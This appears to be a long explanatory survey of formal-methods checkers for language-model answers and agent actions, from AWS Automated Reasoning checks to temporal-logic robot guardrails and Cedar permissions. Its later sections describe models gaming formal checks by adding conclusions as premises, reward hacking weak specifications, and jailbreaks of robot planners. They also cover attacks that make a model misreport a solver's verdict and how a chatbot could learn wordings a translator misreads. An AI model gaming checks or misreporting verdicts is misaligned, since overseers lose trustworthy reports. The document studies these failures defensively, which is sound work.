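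Other problems came from exceptions. The policy says near the beginning that passengers who miss a flight that operated get no refund, and it lists exceptions later. ARc had turned both the general rule and the exceptions into unconditional rules. When a test described a passenger whom the airline had refused to let board, one rule required a refund and another forbade it, so the finding was "Impossible". The rules can all be true together as long as nobody is denied boarding, so checking only for consistency would miss this conflict, and the reviewers needed a test about such a passenger to find it.

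The review clearly improved the policy, but 62 decisions are too few to show that wrong approvals are rare. A check that approves 15% of bad answers would approve none of 18 bad answers about one time in 20. The reviewers could also run about two-thirds of the tests while correcting the rules, so only about 20 tests were new. If six of those were bad answers, a check that approves 40% of bad answers would have about a one in 20 chance of approving none of them. After the review, ARc still failed to approve 24 of the 44 good answers.

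### Revising answers until they pass

A chatbot can use ARc's findings to improve its answers. An and colleagues tried this on policies from six businesses, sending each unapproved answer back to a language model with ARc's explanation. After three rounds, the share of answers that ARc approved rose from 10.8% to 43.9%. Most of the gain came from "Satisfiable" answers, where the solver could identify a missing condition. For example, the model might change "You will get the £800" to "You can't get the £800 until a manager approves it", which follows from the shop's rule.

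Revising the answer helped less when the translators disagreed or couldn't translate the text. In those cases, the problem was often that the policy lacked a variable or had two with overlapping meanings, which rewriting the answer couldn't fix.

On the ConditionalQA items, ten rounds of revision raised ARc's approvals from 55 to 123 of 522. Language-model judges approved far more answers. A single judge approved 94.6% after one round and 99.8% after ten. Of the 14 questions that can't be answered from the documents, the single judge eventually approved answers to all 14, three judges approved answers to nine, and ARc approved an answer to one.

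An and colleagues used two of the judge-based methods, rather than manual review, to check whether the other revised answers were correct. One method rejected about a quarter of the 123 answers ARc had approved, and the other rejected more than 40%. Both methods also reject many good answers, so these rates don't show how often ARc was wrong.

### Long documents and slow replies

An and colleagues also ran the first half of ARc on a 274-page document, which produced 1,467 rules, 1,968 variables and 600 lists of possible values. They reported how the formal policy grew with the document, but not whether the rules were correct. At two minutes per rule, reading them all once would take about 49 hours, and the reviewer would still have to consider how the rules interact. With so many variables, the translators may also be less likely to choose the same ones.

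Checking one question and answer took 5 to 15 seconds on average. The product can't check an answer while the chatbot is still writing it, so a customer would have to wait for the complete answer and then for the check. Checking an answer revised three times would take 20 to 60 seconds, plus the time for the rewrites.

An and colleagues say that tables of numbers, cross-references and unstated assumptions are difficult to formalize without human help. Ambiguous pronouns, nested clauses, negations and unclear time limits can also cause wrong translations. Refund policies contain most of these. According to AWS's guide, the product supports only US English and may time out on some arithmetic, such as exponents.

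### "Up to 99% accuracy"

AWS's launch notice, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs". AWS repeated the phrase "up to 99% accuracy" in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (June 2026).

The slogan probably refers to soundness, the only published result near 99%. Most readers would take it to mean that the product recognizes nearly all correct answers, but in the main experiment, the strictest setting recognized 15.6% of them. Accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all answers classified correctly, was 42.7%, while approving every answer would have scored 66.9%. Even with the reviewed airline policy, accuracy was 61.3%.

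In *Prove It, Part 2*, an AWS post aimed at startups, Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026) say automated reasoning gives "full coverage" at a fraction of the cost of manual checking. A company can run the check on every answer instead of a sample. But at the strictest setting in the main experiment, 89% of decisions ended without an approval. If people had to read all of those answers, most of the manual work would remain.

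In June 2026, after these tests, AWS introduced two ways to improve a policy automatically (*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026). One changes the policy until it passes the customer's tests. The other rewrites variable descriptions and types so that translators disagree less often.

These tools should reduce the hours that the airline review required, but the announcement doesn't report how much they improve precision or recall. A company would also need to hold some tests back from the system, because if the system changes the rules to pass every test, passing those tests no longer shows that the rules are right. Clearer descriptions could likewise lead all three translators to agree on the wrong variable.

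AWS has also extended the approach from answers to actions. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a preview service that blocks actions that violate a company's policy.

### Newer judges and similar systems

No outside group appears to have published a test of ARc, and its published comparisons use a judge from early 2025. Judges have improved a lot since then, and so have the models ARc could use as translators, but nobody has published a comparison that uses current models for both.

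Recent work on similar tasks suggests that language models still have difficulty applying written policies. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten leading models and five specialized ones on policies supplied in the prompt, and found them far from reliable, especially when one rule depended on another. The models did better when they evaluated each rule separately.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) turns a company's contract guidelines into formal rules and has a model answer specific questions about each contract. On a combined measure of precision and recall for finding violations, it scored 30.8 points above the best prompted model. The prompted models flagged many acceptable contracts. They were also inconsistent, and the share of cases they got right in all ten runs was 7 to 9 percentage points lower than the share they got right in a single run.

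Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, tested a design close to ARc's. Claude Opus 4.7 translated each policy into logic once. For each question, a smaller model extracted the facts and a solver worked out the answer. The figures are the percentages of correct answers when GPT-OSS 120B either extracted the facts or answered directly with the policy in its prompt:

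| Task | Policy in the prompt | Facts and a solver |
|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees | 38% | 100% |
| Income tax | 7% | 31% |
| Salary rules for basketball trades | 25% | 48% |
| Workplace conduct | 95% | 96% |

The solver helped most with calculations. It made almost no difference for workplace conduct, where the rules are simple but it is hard to judge whether somebody's behavior breaks them.

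The gap for baggage fees probably overstates the solver's advantage. Models with the policy in their prompt replied with an average of only 63 tokens on that task and 28 on income tax, too few to write out much of the arithmetic. A current model that could reason at length would probably do much better.

On income tax, the score was 31% whichever of the four models extracted the facts, although the models differed widely in ability. This suggests that the main fault was in the formal policy they shared, and Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their translated policies were incomplete. Neither a better fact extractor nor agreement among several extractors could repair an incomplete policy.

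A policy checker can also use explicit rules without a solver. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) converts a policy into an ordinary Python program that sends narrow questions to small language models and combines their answers. Another model repeatedly generates cases where the program might depart from the policy, and the system revises the program to handle them. The finished programs were about as accurate as leading reasoning models and cost much less to run. When rerun on the same material, the reasoning models changed a substantial share of their verdicts, while the programs changed very few.

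Python can express counts, loops and conditional questions that would be awkward in ARc's logic. A reviewer can also trace each verdict to the answers that produced it, as with ARc's findings. But the program doesn't come with a proof, and during development a strong language model decides which of the program's verdicts count as mistakes. If that model misreads the policy, the system will revise the program to match the misreading.

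## Checking plans and actions before they run

An AI agent can do more for the shop than write replies. To pay a refund, it might send the payment software a request like this:

```
pay_refund(order="C-1042", amount=800, card="4471")
```

Such a request, known as a tool call, is already close to a formal statement because the tool's name identifies the action and every argument has a label and a type. The shop needs only a short mapping from *pay_refund* to *Paid* and from *amount* to *Amount*. That mapping covers every payment made with this tool, however the agent describes it to the customer, and the check can run before the shop sends any money.

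Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, found that a program could enforce 74% of the written requirements for agents across three benchmarks, including one for customer service and one for medical records. Of those enforceable requirements, 95% needed only simple checks, mostly of a call's arguments. For example, an airline's software can refuse to cancel a flight that has already flown.

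Agents violated enforceable requirements in 20% to 78% of tasks when the requirements appeared only in the prompt. Program checks eliminated these violations, and agents completed as many tasks as before or more, probably because a blocked agent receives the reason and can try something else. The other 26% of requirements still depend on somebody's judgment.

### A valve and a three-step plan

Some rules concern the order of steps. Suppose a factory's rule is "never open the valve until the pressure is below the limit", and the limit is 5 bar. In temporal logic, using the "weak until" described earlier, this is:

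*(not Open) until Low*

An agent proposes to close the inlet, open the valve and then vent the tank. The tank is at 9 bar, and a model of the equipment predicts that venting will lower the pressure to 2 bar.

A program first converts the formula into an automaton, a small machine that changes state as it reads each step. The automaton starts in the state "waiting". It moves to "released" if the pressure is below the limit, or to "violated" if a step opens the valve while the automaton is still in "waiting".

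| Step | Pressure before the step | State after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Close the inlet | 9 bar | Waiting |
| 2. Open the valve | 9 bar | Violated |
| 3. Vent the tank | Not reached | Not reached |

The program reports step 2. If the agent vents the tank before opening the valve, the pressure is 2 bar when the valve opens, and the plan passes.

This test follows one predicted course of events, while a model checker examines every course that the equipment model allows. If the model allows the vent to stick, the checker finds that the valve can open at 9 bar even in the reordered plan. The agent could then add a step that reads the gauge and stops the plan if the pressure is still too high.

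The formula also lets the agent open the valve after the pressure has climbed back to 9 bar, because the automaton stays in "released" once it gets there. The factory probably meant *always (if Open, then Low)*, but a translator that follows the word "until" closely would miss this.

### Translating requirements into temporal logic

English is often unclear about time. "Signal READY holds" could mean that it holds now, at the next step or always. Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel (2024), in *Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models*, report that GPT-4 produced over 100,000 different formulas for one part of a hardware specification.

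SynthTL breaks a long requirement into a tree of short phrases. A language model translates each phrase, a person accepts or corrects the result, and a program assembles the pieces by fixed rules. The person never has to read the full formula. A model checker then tests the formula against the hardware design. If the test fails, the program identifies the pieces that could be responsible.

Mendoza and colleagues tried this on three specifications, averaging 449 words, for a communication system used in computer chips. All six runs, three with GPT-3.5 and three with GPT-4, produced a correct formula. But the reviewer had to rewrite 37.5% of the small formulas on average, and GPT-4 needed nearly as many corrections as GPT-3.5. The experiment also assumed that the reviewer always recognized a correct small formula. An earlier tool, which had a language model assemble the small formulas, failed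 all six times even though it started with correct ones.

Mendoza and colleagues tested the search for faulty pieces by deliberately inserting errors. The program always flagged the faulty piece, but it flagged 57% of all pieces on average. A stricter version flagged 38.5% of pieces and included the faulty one 97% of the time.

More recent translators need less correction. NeuroSTAR, described earlier, was almost always right on its filtered test sets.

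### RoboGuard: checking a robot's whole plan

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, tested whether temporal logic could stop a robot whose planner had been jailbroken. Their system, RoboGuard, starts with three general rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas. It works as follows:

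1. A language model reads the rules and the robot's current map of areas and objects. It doesn't see the user's request, so the user can't directly persuade it to drop a rule.
2. The model writes formulas about specific actions, such as never driving to the spot where a person is standing.
3. A program converts the formulas into an automaton and runs the robot's plan through it.
4. If the plan passes, the robot carries it out. Otherwise RoboGuard replaces it with one that satisfies the formulas.

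The tests covered seven harmful tasks, such as blocking an emergency exit, with ten wordings of each in three kinds of simulated environment. GPT-4o wrote both the plans and the formulas.

| Type of request | Unsafe plans carried out without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Automated jailbreak | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Automated jailbreak with access to RoboGuard's internal state | Not tested | 5.2% |

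Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard's final plan always satisfies the formulas, so the failures came from formulas that were wrong or missing. In some cases, the model had to recognize that a hammer could be a weapon. Without step-by-step reasoning, the success rate of attacks in the office environment rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

RoboGuard let the robot complete all ten safe tasks, but that is a small sample. A guardrail that blocked 20% of safe tasks would still allow all ten about one time in nine.

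### AgentSpec: checking one action at a time

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for rules that apply just before an agent acts. Each rule has a trigger, conditions and a response. The shop's rule might be:

```
rule @large_refund
trigger pay_refund
check amount_over_500
      !manager_approved
enforce user_inspection
end
```

If the agent tries to pay more than £500 without approval, AgentSpec pauses the payment and prompts a person for approval. It can instead stop the agent, have the agent's model re-evaluate the payment, or carry out a fixed action. Checking the conditions takes a few milliseconds.

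Checking each action separately lets a rule use what has happened, such as the current gauge reading, instead of a prediction. But it may stop a job halfway through, for example after the agent has closed the inlet. RoboGuard's approach can reject the whole plan before the first step.

In tests on household robot tasks, the agent without AgentSpec completed between 0% and 79% of the hazardous tasks, depending on the hazard. With AgentSpec and hand-written rules, it completed none. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the result doesn't show how well the rules would handle unfamiliar hazards.

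They also had OpenAI's o1 write rules, which stopped 95.6% of the hazardous household tasks in the test. One rule meant to keep unsuitable objects off a hot stove missed a kettle full of wine. Another, based on the vague guideline "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", banned all pouring, including watering a plant. For self-driving cars, the model's rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios, while rules adapted from earlier work prevented them in all eight.

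### ShieldAgent: rules with weights

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) checks a web agent's actions against rules drawn from long policy documents. GPT-4o extracts the rules in temporal logic and rewrites vague ones, and the system groups them by the action they govern. When the agent is about to act, language models and other tools decide whether each condition in the relevant rules is true, and a program then checks the rules.

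ShieldAgent learns a weight for each rule from labeled examples, because some extracted rules are wrong or matter less than others. An action that breaks a rule can still pass if the rule's weight is low enough. This reduces false alarms, but approval doesn't prove that the action follows every rule.

ShieldAgent correctly classified about 91% of recordings of agents under attack and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe recordings. It identified 90.1% of the broken rules, while GPT-4o with the full policy in its prompt identified 31.5%. ShieldAgent took about 32 seconds per recording, roughly five times as long as GPT-4o.

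The results were less impressive when ShieldAgent advised a working agent. Across six websites, 50.7% to 80.5% of the tasks that the agent completed complied with policy, compared with 22.8% to 67.9% without ShieldAgent.

### Permissions in Cedar

Companies already use permission systems to control which employees and programs can do what. Cedar is a language for writing such permissions, developed at Amazon Web Services. In Cedar, the shop's rule could be:

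```
permit (principal, action == Action::"payRefund", resource)
when { context.amount <= 500 || context.managerApproved };
```

This lets anyone pay a refund of up to £500, or a larger one that a manager has approved. Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes how a program translates Cedar policies for a solver, which can prove that two policies allow exactly the same requests. *Cedar* (2024) reports that the language's developers also used the proof assistant Lean to prove important properties of its design.

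When Cedar evaluates a request, it ignores any rule that causes an error. If it ignores a "forbid" rule, a payment that the rule should have blocked may go through.

Writing correct Cedar is still difficult for language models. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, gave models 375 sets of requirements and tested each policy for requests that it wrongly allowed or wrongly refused:

| Model | Valid Cedar | Passed every test |
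|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 30.7% |

One set of requirements lets finance managers make payments only during business hours. The invoice must also be approved, unless the manager is on the company's network. A natural mistake is to write the network exception as a separate "permit" rule, which lets managers on the network make payments outside business hours.

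The models had one attempt each, and their policies passed more than 70% of the individual tests on average. Some failures may be due to errors in the tests, since language models helped write them. Zhou and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model with feedback from the tests, and its policies passed all of them 46.9% of the time.

Reviewing the rules in small pieces helps. In Vatsa, Shome and colleagues' *AutoCedar* (2026), a language model proposes a vocabulary and a separate condition for each requirement. A person or another model approves each piece. A program combines the approved pieces into limits on what the policy must and must not allow. The model then writes the policy, and a solver returns specific requests on which it violates the limits, until none remain.

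On 200 cases with known correct policies, AutoCedar produced an equivalent policy in 89%, compared with 66% for direct generation with the same model. Vatsa and colleagues also tested 316 requests based on requirements for course registration, conference reviewing and health records. AutoCedar's vocabulary could express 270 of them, and its policies decided 268 correctly. Direct generation could express 253 but decided 109 correctly, mainly because its vocabulary for health records was too general to distinguish between cases.

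Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, applied Cedar to agents that work with medical records. They started with a policy of 88 rules, 23 of which already had checks written by hand by Hong and colleagues. Mondl and colleagues used a model to translate more of the policy into Cedar, then ran the result on recordings of agents at work.

On ordinary tasks, the Cedar policies blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which an agent tried to change a record. The agents may have broken the policy that often, or the rules may have been too strict. The study didn't measure how much useful work the agents could still do. Because the runs were recorded, the agents couldn't respond to a block, for example by asking for a missing confirmation.

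### Checking the text that an agent writes

Some steps in a plan produce text. The shop might tell an agent to write an apology of at most 100 words, in a positive tone, that mentions a voucher. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* describes NSVIF, a checker that tests each requirement separately. A model writes short programs to count the words and look for "voucher", another call to the model judges the tone, and a solver combines the results.

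The test used 820 pieces of writing, of which 429 broke their instructions. All the methods below used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025:

| Method | Bad texts passed, of 429 | Good texts rejected, of 391 |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 347 | 2 |
| Judges with three roles that debate | 117 | 60 |
| Solver, with the model judging each requirement | 81 | 49 |
| NSVIF | 23 | 18 |

Much of the improvement came from using programs for tasks such as counting words, where GPT-4.1 tended to estimate. A newer judge would probably do better. Topic and tone were the only requirements that needed judgment, and mistakes about them caused 12 of the 18 wrong rejections.

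The method also needs a capable model. GPT-4o-mini put at least one requirement in the wrong category in 508 of the 820 cases. For example, it might test whether a text was about education by writing a program that looked for the word "education". With this model, NSVIF passed only about a quarter of the good texts.

### False blocks and missed violations

These systems did different jobs in different tests, so the figures below don't rank them:

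| System | Unsafe cases missed | Effect on safe cases |
|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard | 2.3%, or 5.2% against the strongest attack | None of ten tasks blocked |
| AgentSpec, hand-written household rules | 0% | Completed tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3% |
| AgentSpec, household rules by o1 | 4.4% | Unclear |
| ShieldAgent | About 13%, if half the recordings were unsafe | 4.8% wrongly flagged |
| NSVIF with GPT-4.1 | 5.4% | 4.6% wrongly rejected |
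| Cedar policies for medical records | Not measured | Not measured |

The effect of o1's rules on safe tasks is unclear because Wang and colleagues use "precision" and "recall" inconsistently. They call the 95.6% figure precision, although it is the share of hazardous tasks caught, which is normally called recall.

When most actions are safe, even a low rate of false blocks can mean that most blocks are mistakes. Suppose a web agent does 1,000 jobs and ten are unsafe. At ShieldAgent's rates, the check would stop about nine of the unsafe jobs and 48 of the safe ones, so more than four in five blocks would be mistakes. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may switch off a protection that gets in the way too often.

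### What counts as fragile, or external

A rule against throwing fragile objects works only if the system can determine which objects are fragile. This requires grounding, the link between a symbol and the thing it stands for. AgentSpec handles this with short programs, one of which lists the things a robot may safely pour water into. A list gives the same answer every time, but someone has to keep it complete. A language model can classify objects that aren't on a list, but it may fail to flag a hammer as a possible weapon.

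Office work has the same difficulty. Suppose the shop forbids sending customer data to external addresses. A program can compare each address with the shop's own domain, but this would block messages to the shop's outside accountant and allow messages to an internal address that automatically forwards mail elsewhere.

A check can also fail when two people share a name. In one AgentSpec example, a user regularly sends money to his son Bob. If a new colleague is also called Bob, a check based only on the name could approve a payment to the wrong person.

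In AutoCedar, an early mistake of this kind can affect every later check. In one example, the members of a band are allowed to download their own album. If the vocabulary records only that a user is a "band member", members of any band can download it. The solver can't detect the mistake because the limits it tests use the same vocabulary.

### Effects that the model leaves out

If the factory's equipment model doesn't allow for the vent sticking, the model checker will approve a plan that never reads the gauge. Similarly, the shop might assume that every call to *pay_refund* makes one payment. If a payment succeeds but the confirmation gets lost, the agent may try again and pay twice. The medical policy's rule against repeating a write in this way fired 173 times in Mondl and colleagues' test.

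RoboGuard can correct some omissions while the robot works. In one test, a user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map showed nobody, so RoboGuard allowed the robot to explore. Once the robot detected a person, RoboGuard wrote a new formula and blocked the collision. This works when the first steps are harmless and the robot's sensors are reliable. It wouldn't help with a single irreversible action based on a wrong map.

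### Harmful combinations of permitted steps

Two £400 refunds for the same camera each satisfy a £500 limit. Cedar evaluates each request without any record of earlier ones, so a policy could limit the total only if the shop's software kept a running total and included it in each request.

Leaks of information are harder to catch. An agent may have permission to read the customer list, save files and email suppliers. If it reads the list, saves it in a file and emails the file to a supplier, it has leaked the data in three permitted steps. The shop could use temporal logic to forbid all external email after the agent has read the list, but that would also stop the agent from ordering more cameras. More precise methods track where each piece of data goes, but they take more work to build.

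### Rules that nobody wrote

Hong and colleagues also reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security. They found that 61% gave no requirements and relied on agents' common sense. Another 24% gave only general goals, such as refusing "unsafe" requests, and didn't define terms like "unsafe". A program can't enforce such goals until someone turns them into specific rules.

Cedar gives some protection against omissions because it refuses any action that no rule permits. A company loses that protection if it adds a rule that permits everything by default, as Mondl and colleagues did. Their policies stopped only actions that another rule forbade. Keeping Cedar's default refusal would be safer, but the agent would then need a new permission for each useful action that nobody had foreseen.

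Permission rules also don't cover what an agent says. If the shop's agent tells a customer that her £800 is on its way but never calls *pay_refund*, Cedar has no request to refuse. Catching the false claim would require checking the message itself.

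## When the checked model can shape the translation

So far, most translation errors have been accidents. That may change if a company trains its chatbot on the checker's verdicts, because training would then favor any answer the checker approves, including bad answers that pass only because they were mistranslated.

The chatbot's influence over the result depends on who writes the formula:

| Who writes the formula | What the shop has to trust | How a bad answer could pass |
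|---|---|---|
| The chatbot | The chatbot's translation of its own answer | The chatbot writes a formula that passes, whatever its answer says. |
| A separate model | The translator's reading of text that the chatbot worded | The chatbot finds a wording that the translator misreads. |
| A fixed grammar | The grammar and the rules that map its output to the policy | The chatbot finds a sentence whose fixed meaning passes but which customers understand differently. |

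A grammar, such as the one behind FOL-Proof, is the hardest of these translation methods to influence because its rules are fixed, though the chatbot still chooses the sentence to be translated.

### Models that formalize their own problems

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested what happens when one model writes both the formulas and the proof. They used 203 problems from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, another logic test. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translated each problem into Lean, tried to prove the conclusion or its negation, and answered "true", "false" or "uncertain". A model could get Lean to accept a proof by listing the conclusion as a premise.

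Kim and colleagues count an unfaithful translation as gaming if it allows a proof that a faithful translation would not. This definition doesn't depend on the model's intent.

In the one-stage design, the model wrote the translation and proof together. There were three versions of the task:

- The model chose its own answer.
- The prompt told the model which answer to prove, once "true" and once "false", and let it report failure.
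- The prompt did the same but hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

The models mostly didn't force proofs. When they chose their own answers, 94% to 98% of their "true" and "false" answers were right, and they answered "uncertain" 27% to 43% of the time. When told to prove a wrong answer, they usually reported failure.

Claude Opus 4.5 then judged 124 cases in which Lean had accepted a proof of a wrong answer, and found the translation faithful in 95 and unfaithful in 29. The hint may have had an effect, since 17 of the 49 errors made with it involved unfaithful translations, compared with 12 of the other 75. The figure of 95 needs caution because a valid proof from a faithful translation should give the right answer, so either those problems were faulty or ambiguous, or the judge missed translation errors.

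In the two-stage design, the model first translated the problem without proving anything. It then got its translation back, with instructions to add a proof and change nothing else. GPT-5 nevertheless added premises in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues classified, it added the conclusion itself as a premise. This tended to happen after earlier proof attempts had failed. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its translation at this stage, but some of its original translations were wrong.

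In one problem, a premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. Nothing in the text connects Tokyo to the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 translated the two statements separately, failed to find a proof, and added the conclusion as a premise, though it still answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 instead translated "in Tokyo" as "at the last Olympics", which made the premise identical to the conclusion. It wrote in its reasoning that this reading would make the proof trivial.

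A simple program can compare the two versions of the premises and catch what GPT-5 did. It can't catch DeepSeek-R1's error, because the translation was already wrong when the first stage ended.

Kim and colleagues found no evidence of systematic gaming in the one-stage design, but their samples were small. They had 29 unfaithful errors and, after removing faulty problems, four FOLIO problems that a model had "proved" both true and false. The judge was also unreliable, missing six subtle errors in the 50 decisions they reviewed by hand. Some right answers may also rest on unfaithful translations.

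A bigger limitation is that the study prompted these models but did not train them to pass the check. Its results are therefore weak evidence about a chatbot that has had thousands of chances to learn what the checker accepts.

### Correct code and a wrong specification

A model that solves a problem correctly may still describe it wrongly. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had models write specifications for 581 programming contest problems, then tested each specification on inputs and outputs known to be right or wrong. In one of their simpler examples, a program must return the *first* position of a number in a sorted list. A specification that allows any position where the number occurs would also accept a program that returns a later one.

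GPT-5.3 Codex wrote wrong specifications for 187 problems that Agarwal and colleagues could also use to test its programming. In separate runs, it solved 153 of them correctly in Python, so it could evidently work out what most of them required and still specify them wrongly.

Many of the faulty specifications were too weak, meaning they accepted something they should have rejected. About 77% of the model's specifications accepted everything they should, but only 58% also rejected everything they should. Weak specifications are easy to overlook because they still accept correct programs. When GPT-5.3 Codex judged its own faulty specifications, it passed 49 of 191.

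Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) give an even simpler example in *claimcheck*. If a specification for sorting a list requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Their tests included 182 specifications that did not match the English requirement, and the verifier accepted the accompanying program in every case.

### Training on a checker's verdicts

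In 2024, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, used a formal check to train Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to write driving instructions:

1. The model writes several lists of steps for a task, such as turning right at a traffic light.
2. The same model rewords each list using a fixed vocabulary, such as "car from left" and "turn right".
3. A program turns the steps into a controller, which chooses the car's next action from what the car observes.
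4. A model checker tests the controller against 15 traffic rules in temporal logic, using a simplified model of the road.
5. Training makes the model more likely to write lists that satisfy more of the rules.

The share of rules that the controllers satisfied rose from 60% to over 90% after training on about 3,000 comparisons, and it also rose on driving tasks that were not in the training data. The check found faults that a person might miss. For example, the original instructions for a right turn allowed the car to turn after the light had gone back to red and while another car was coming from the left.

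The trained model's instructions for the same turn satisfied all 15 rules, but they are not obviously safe. The original steps had the car wait for a green light before moving forward. The new ones have it look at the light, then turn if there is no car from the left and no pedestrian on the right, whatever color the light is. Drivers in most of the United States may turn right on red, but only after a full stop, and the new steps don't mention stopping. The rules allowed this change, though one example can't show that training caused it.

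Critics of training a model against a checker expect the model to learn to exploit gaps in the specification, because training rewards any output that passes, including bad ones. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports an example from an experiment that rewarded a small Qwen model for writing programs that a verifier accepted. The model's average reward on new problems rose from 0.02 to 0.58, out of a maximum of 1. The reward function gave nothing to programs that weakened the specification or switched off the verifier, but some of the specifications were already weak. One, for a problem about packing cowbells, required only that the answer not be negative, so the model wrote a program that returned zero. The evidence for such shortcuts comes from five logged problems, so it doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from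 them.

Training the translator has the same risk. *FormaRL* (2025) reports that a translator rewarded only for well-formed output quickly learned to write the same simple statement for every problem.

These results also make a checker's error rate less informative. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that how often a checker makes errors matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger them. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors the model can trigger may ruin it.

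The invented checker in the first section passed 12 of 200 bad answers, or 6%. If those 12 had nothing in common, the chatbot could learn little from them. But suppose they all contained the words "with approval", which the translator took to mean that a manager had already approved the refund. The chatbot could learn to add "with approval" to every promise, and the checker would then pass far more than 6% of bad answers.

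### Hidden rules and separate translators

Defenders of this kind of training reply that developers can test for gaps and close them. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for both sides. In its puzzles, a model sees several trains and has to find a rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". The basic checker tests only whether the answer sorts those trains correctly, so a list of each train's direction also passes. GPT-5 mini never used this kind of shortcut at its lowest reasoning setting, but did so 84 times at its highest.

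Helff and colleagues then trained two identical models with different checkers. The stricter checker renamed the trains before it tested an answer, so a real rule still passed but a list of train names failed. The model trained with the basic checker used the shortcut more and more, while the one trained with the stricter checker hardly used it.

A better check can therefore remove the incentive, once someone notices the problem. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a theorem-proving model learned to produce fake proofs and largely stopped after its developers repaired the check and resumed training from an earlier point.

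Developers need evidence from outside the check to notice such problems. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a language model whose reward rose during training while its answers got worse, and shows limits to what anyone can detect from the checker's verdicts alone. A shop could keep 10 of its 50 rules out of training and use them only for testing. If the chatbot's answers improved on the 40 training rules but not on the other 10, the chatbot would probably have learned to satisfy the checker more than to follow the policy. Yang and colleagues tested their model on new driving tasks but don't report a test on new rules.

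Hidden rules have limits too. The people who wrote them may have overlooked the same things in both sets. And if the shop repeatedly picks the chatbot version that does best on the hidden rules, it is in effect training on them.

The shop could also use one translator for training and a different one in service, since the second might correctly translate a wording that the first mistranslates. This helps less if the two models make similar mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models, used as judges, made such similar errors that together they were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

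What the translator can read also matters. Amster and colleagues had one model describe a formula in English and another compare the description with the original requirement. When the first model could also see the requirement, the share of mismatches the system caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, probably because the description drifted towards what the requirement said. Using two steps helped weaker judges much more than strong ones, and Gemini 3.7 Flash did about as well when it compared the formula directly with the requirement. None of these tests used a model trained to write text that would mislead the judge, so they don't measure how well hiding the requirement would work against such a model.

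### From the solver's verdict to the user

In many systems, a language model receives the solver's result and writes the reply to the user, and that reply can misstate the verdict even when both the formula and the verdict are correct. In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, Huang and Deng (2026) call this possible difference between the verdict and the reply the narration gap.

One study gave five open models verdicts that were certain to be correct and asked the models to report them. Under normal conditions, four of the models always did so, and the fifth reversed the verdict in four of 240 cases. When an attacker could influence other text that the models read, the models reversed the verdict much more often. A prompt that warned them about untrusted text reduced these reversals but did not eliminate them.

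About half of the reversed replies repeated the solver's verdict correctly and then gave the user the opposite conclusion. A monitor that checks only for the correct verdict would pass these replies. Huang and Deng tested five small models and no leading commercial ones, which may be harder to mislead.

Their remedy is to have an ordinary program state the conclusion. If the shop's verdict is "contradicted", the program could send a fixed sentence such as "We can't pay this refund without a manager's approval", so the chatbot couldn't reverse the verdict. But any explanation the chatbot adds could still mislead the customer, and the remedy doesn't correct a wrong formula.

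### Silence and conduct

A translation can only contain what the model wrote. Suppose a customer asks about her £800 refund for a camera, which no manager has approved, and the chatbot replies, "We can't pay this as things stand." The reply follows from the shop's rule, but the chatbot doesn't mention that she could ask a manager to approve the refund today, or that her right to return the camera ends tomorrow. The reply still passes the check because the solver has no formula to test for the missing information.

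Training on the checker's verdicts could make this worse. Every extra claim is another chance to fail the check, so short, unhelpful answers may earn the highest reward.

The shop can require some information by adding a rule such as *if Refused, then MentionsApproval* and having a program check that each refusal tells the customer how to get approval. This works for information the shop knows customers will need. It can't cover every fact that might matter to a particular customer, and some of those facts may not be in the shop's records.

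A model's actions can also differ from what it wrote, just as its written reasoning may not be what caused its answer. Yang and colleagues' check assumes that every action in the instructions succeeds, so it would not detect a car that failed to stop.

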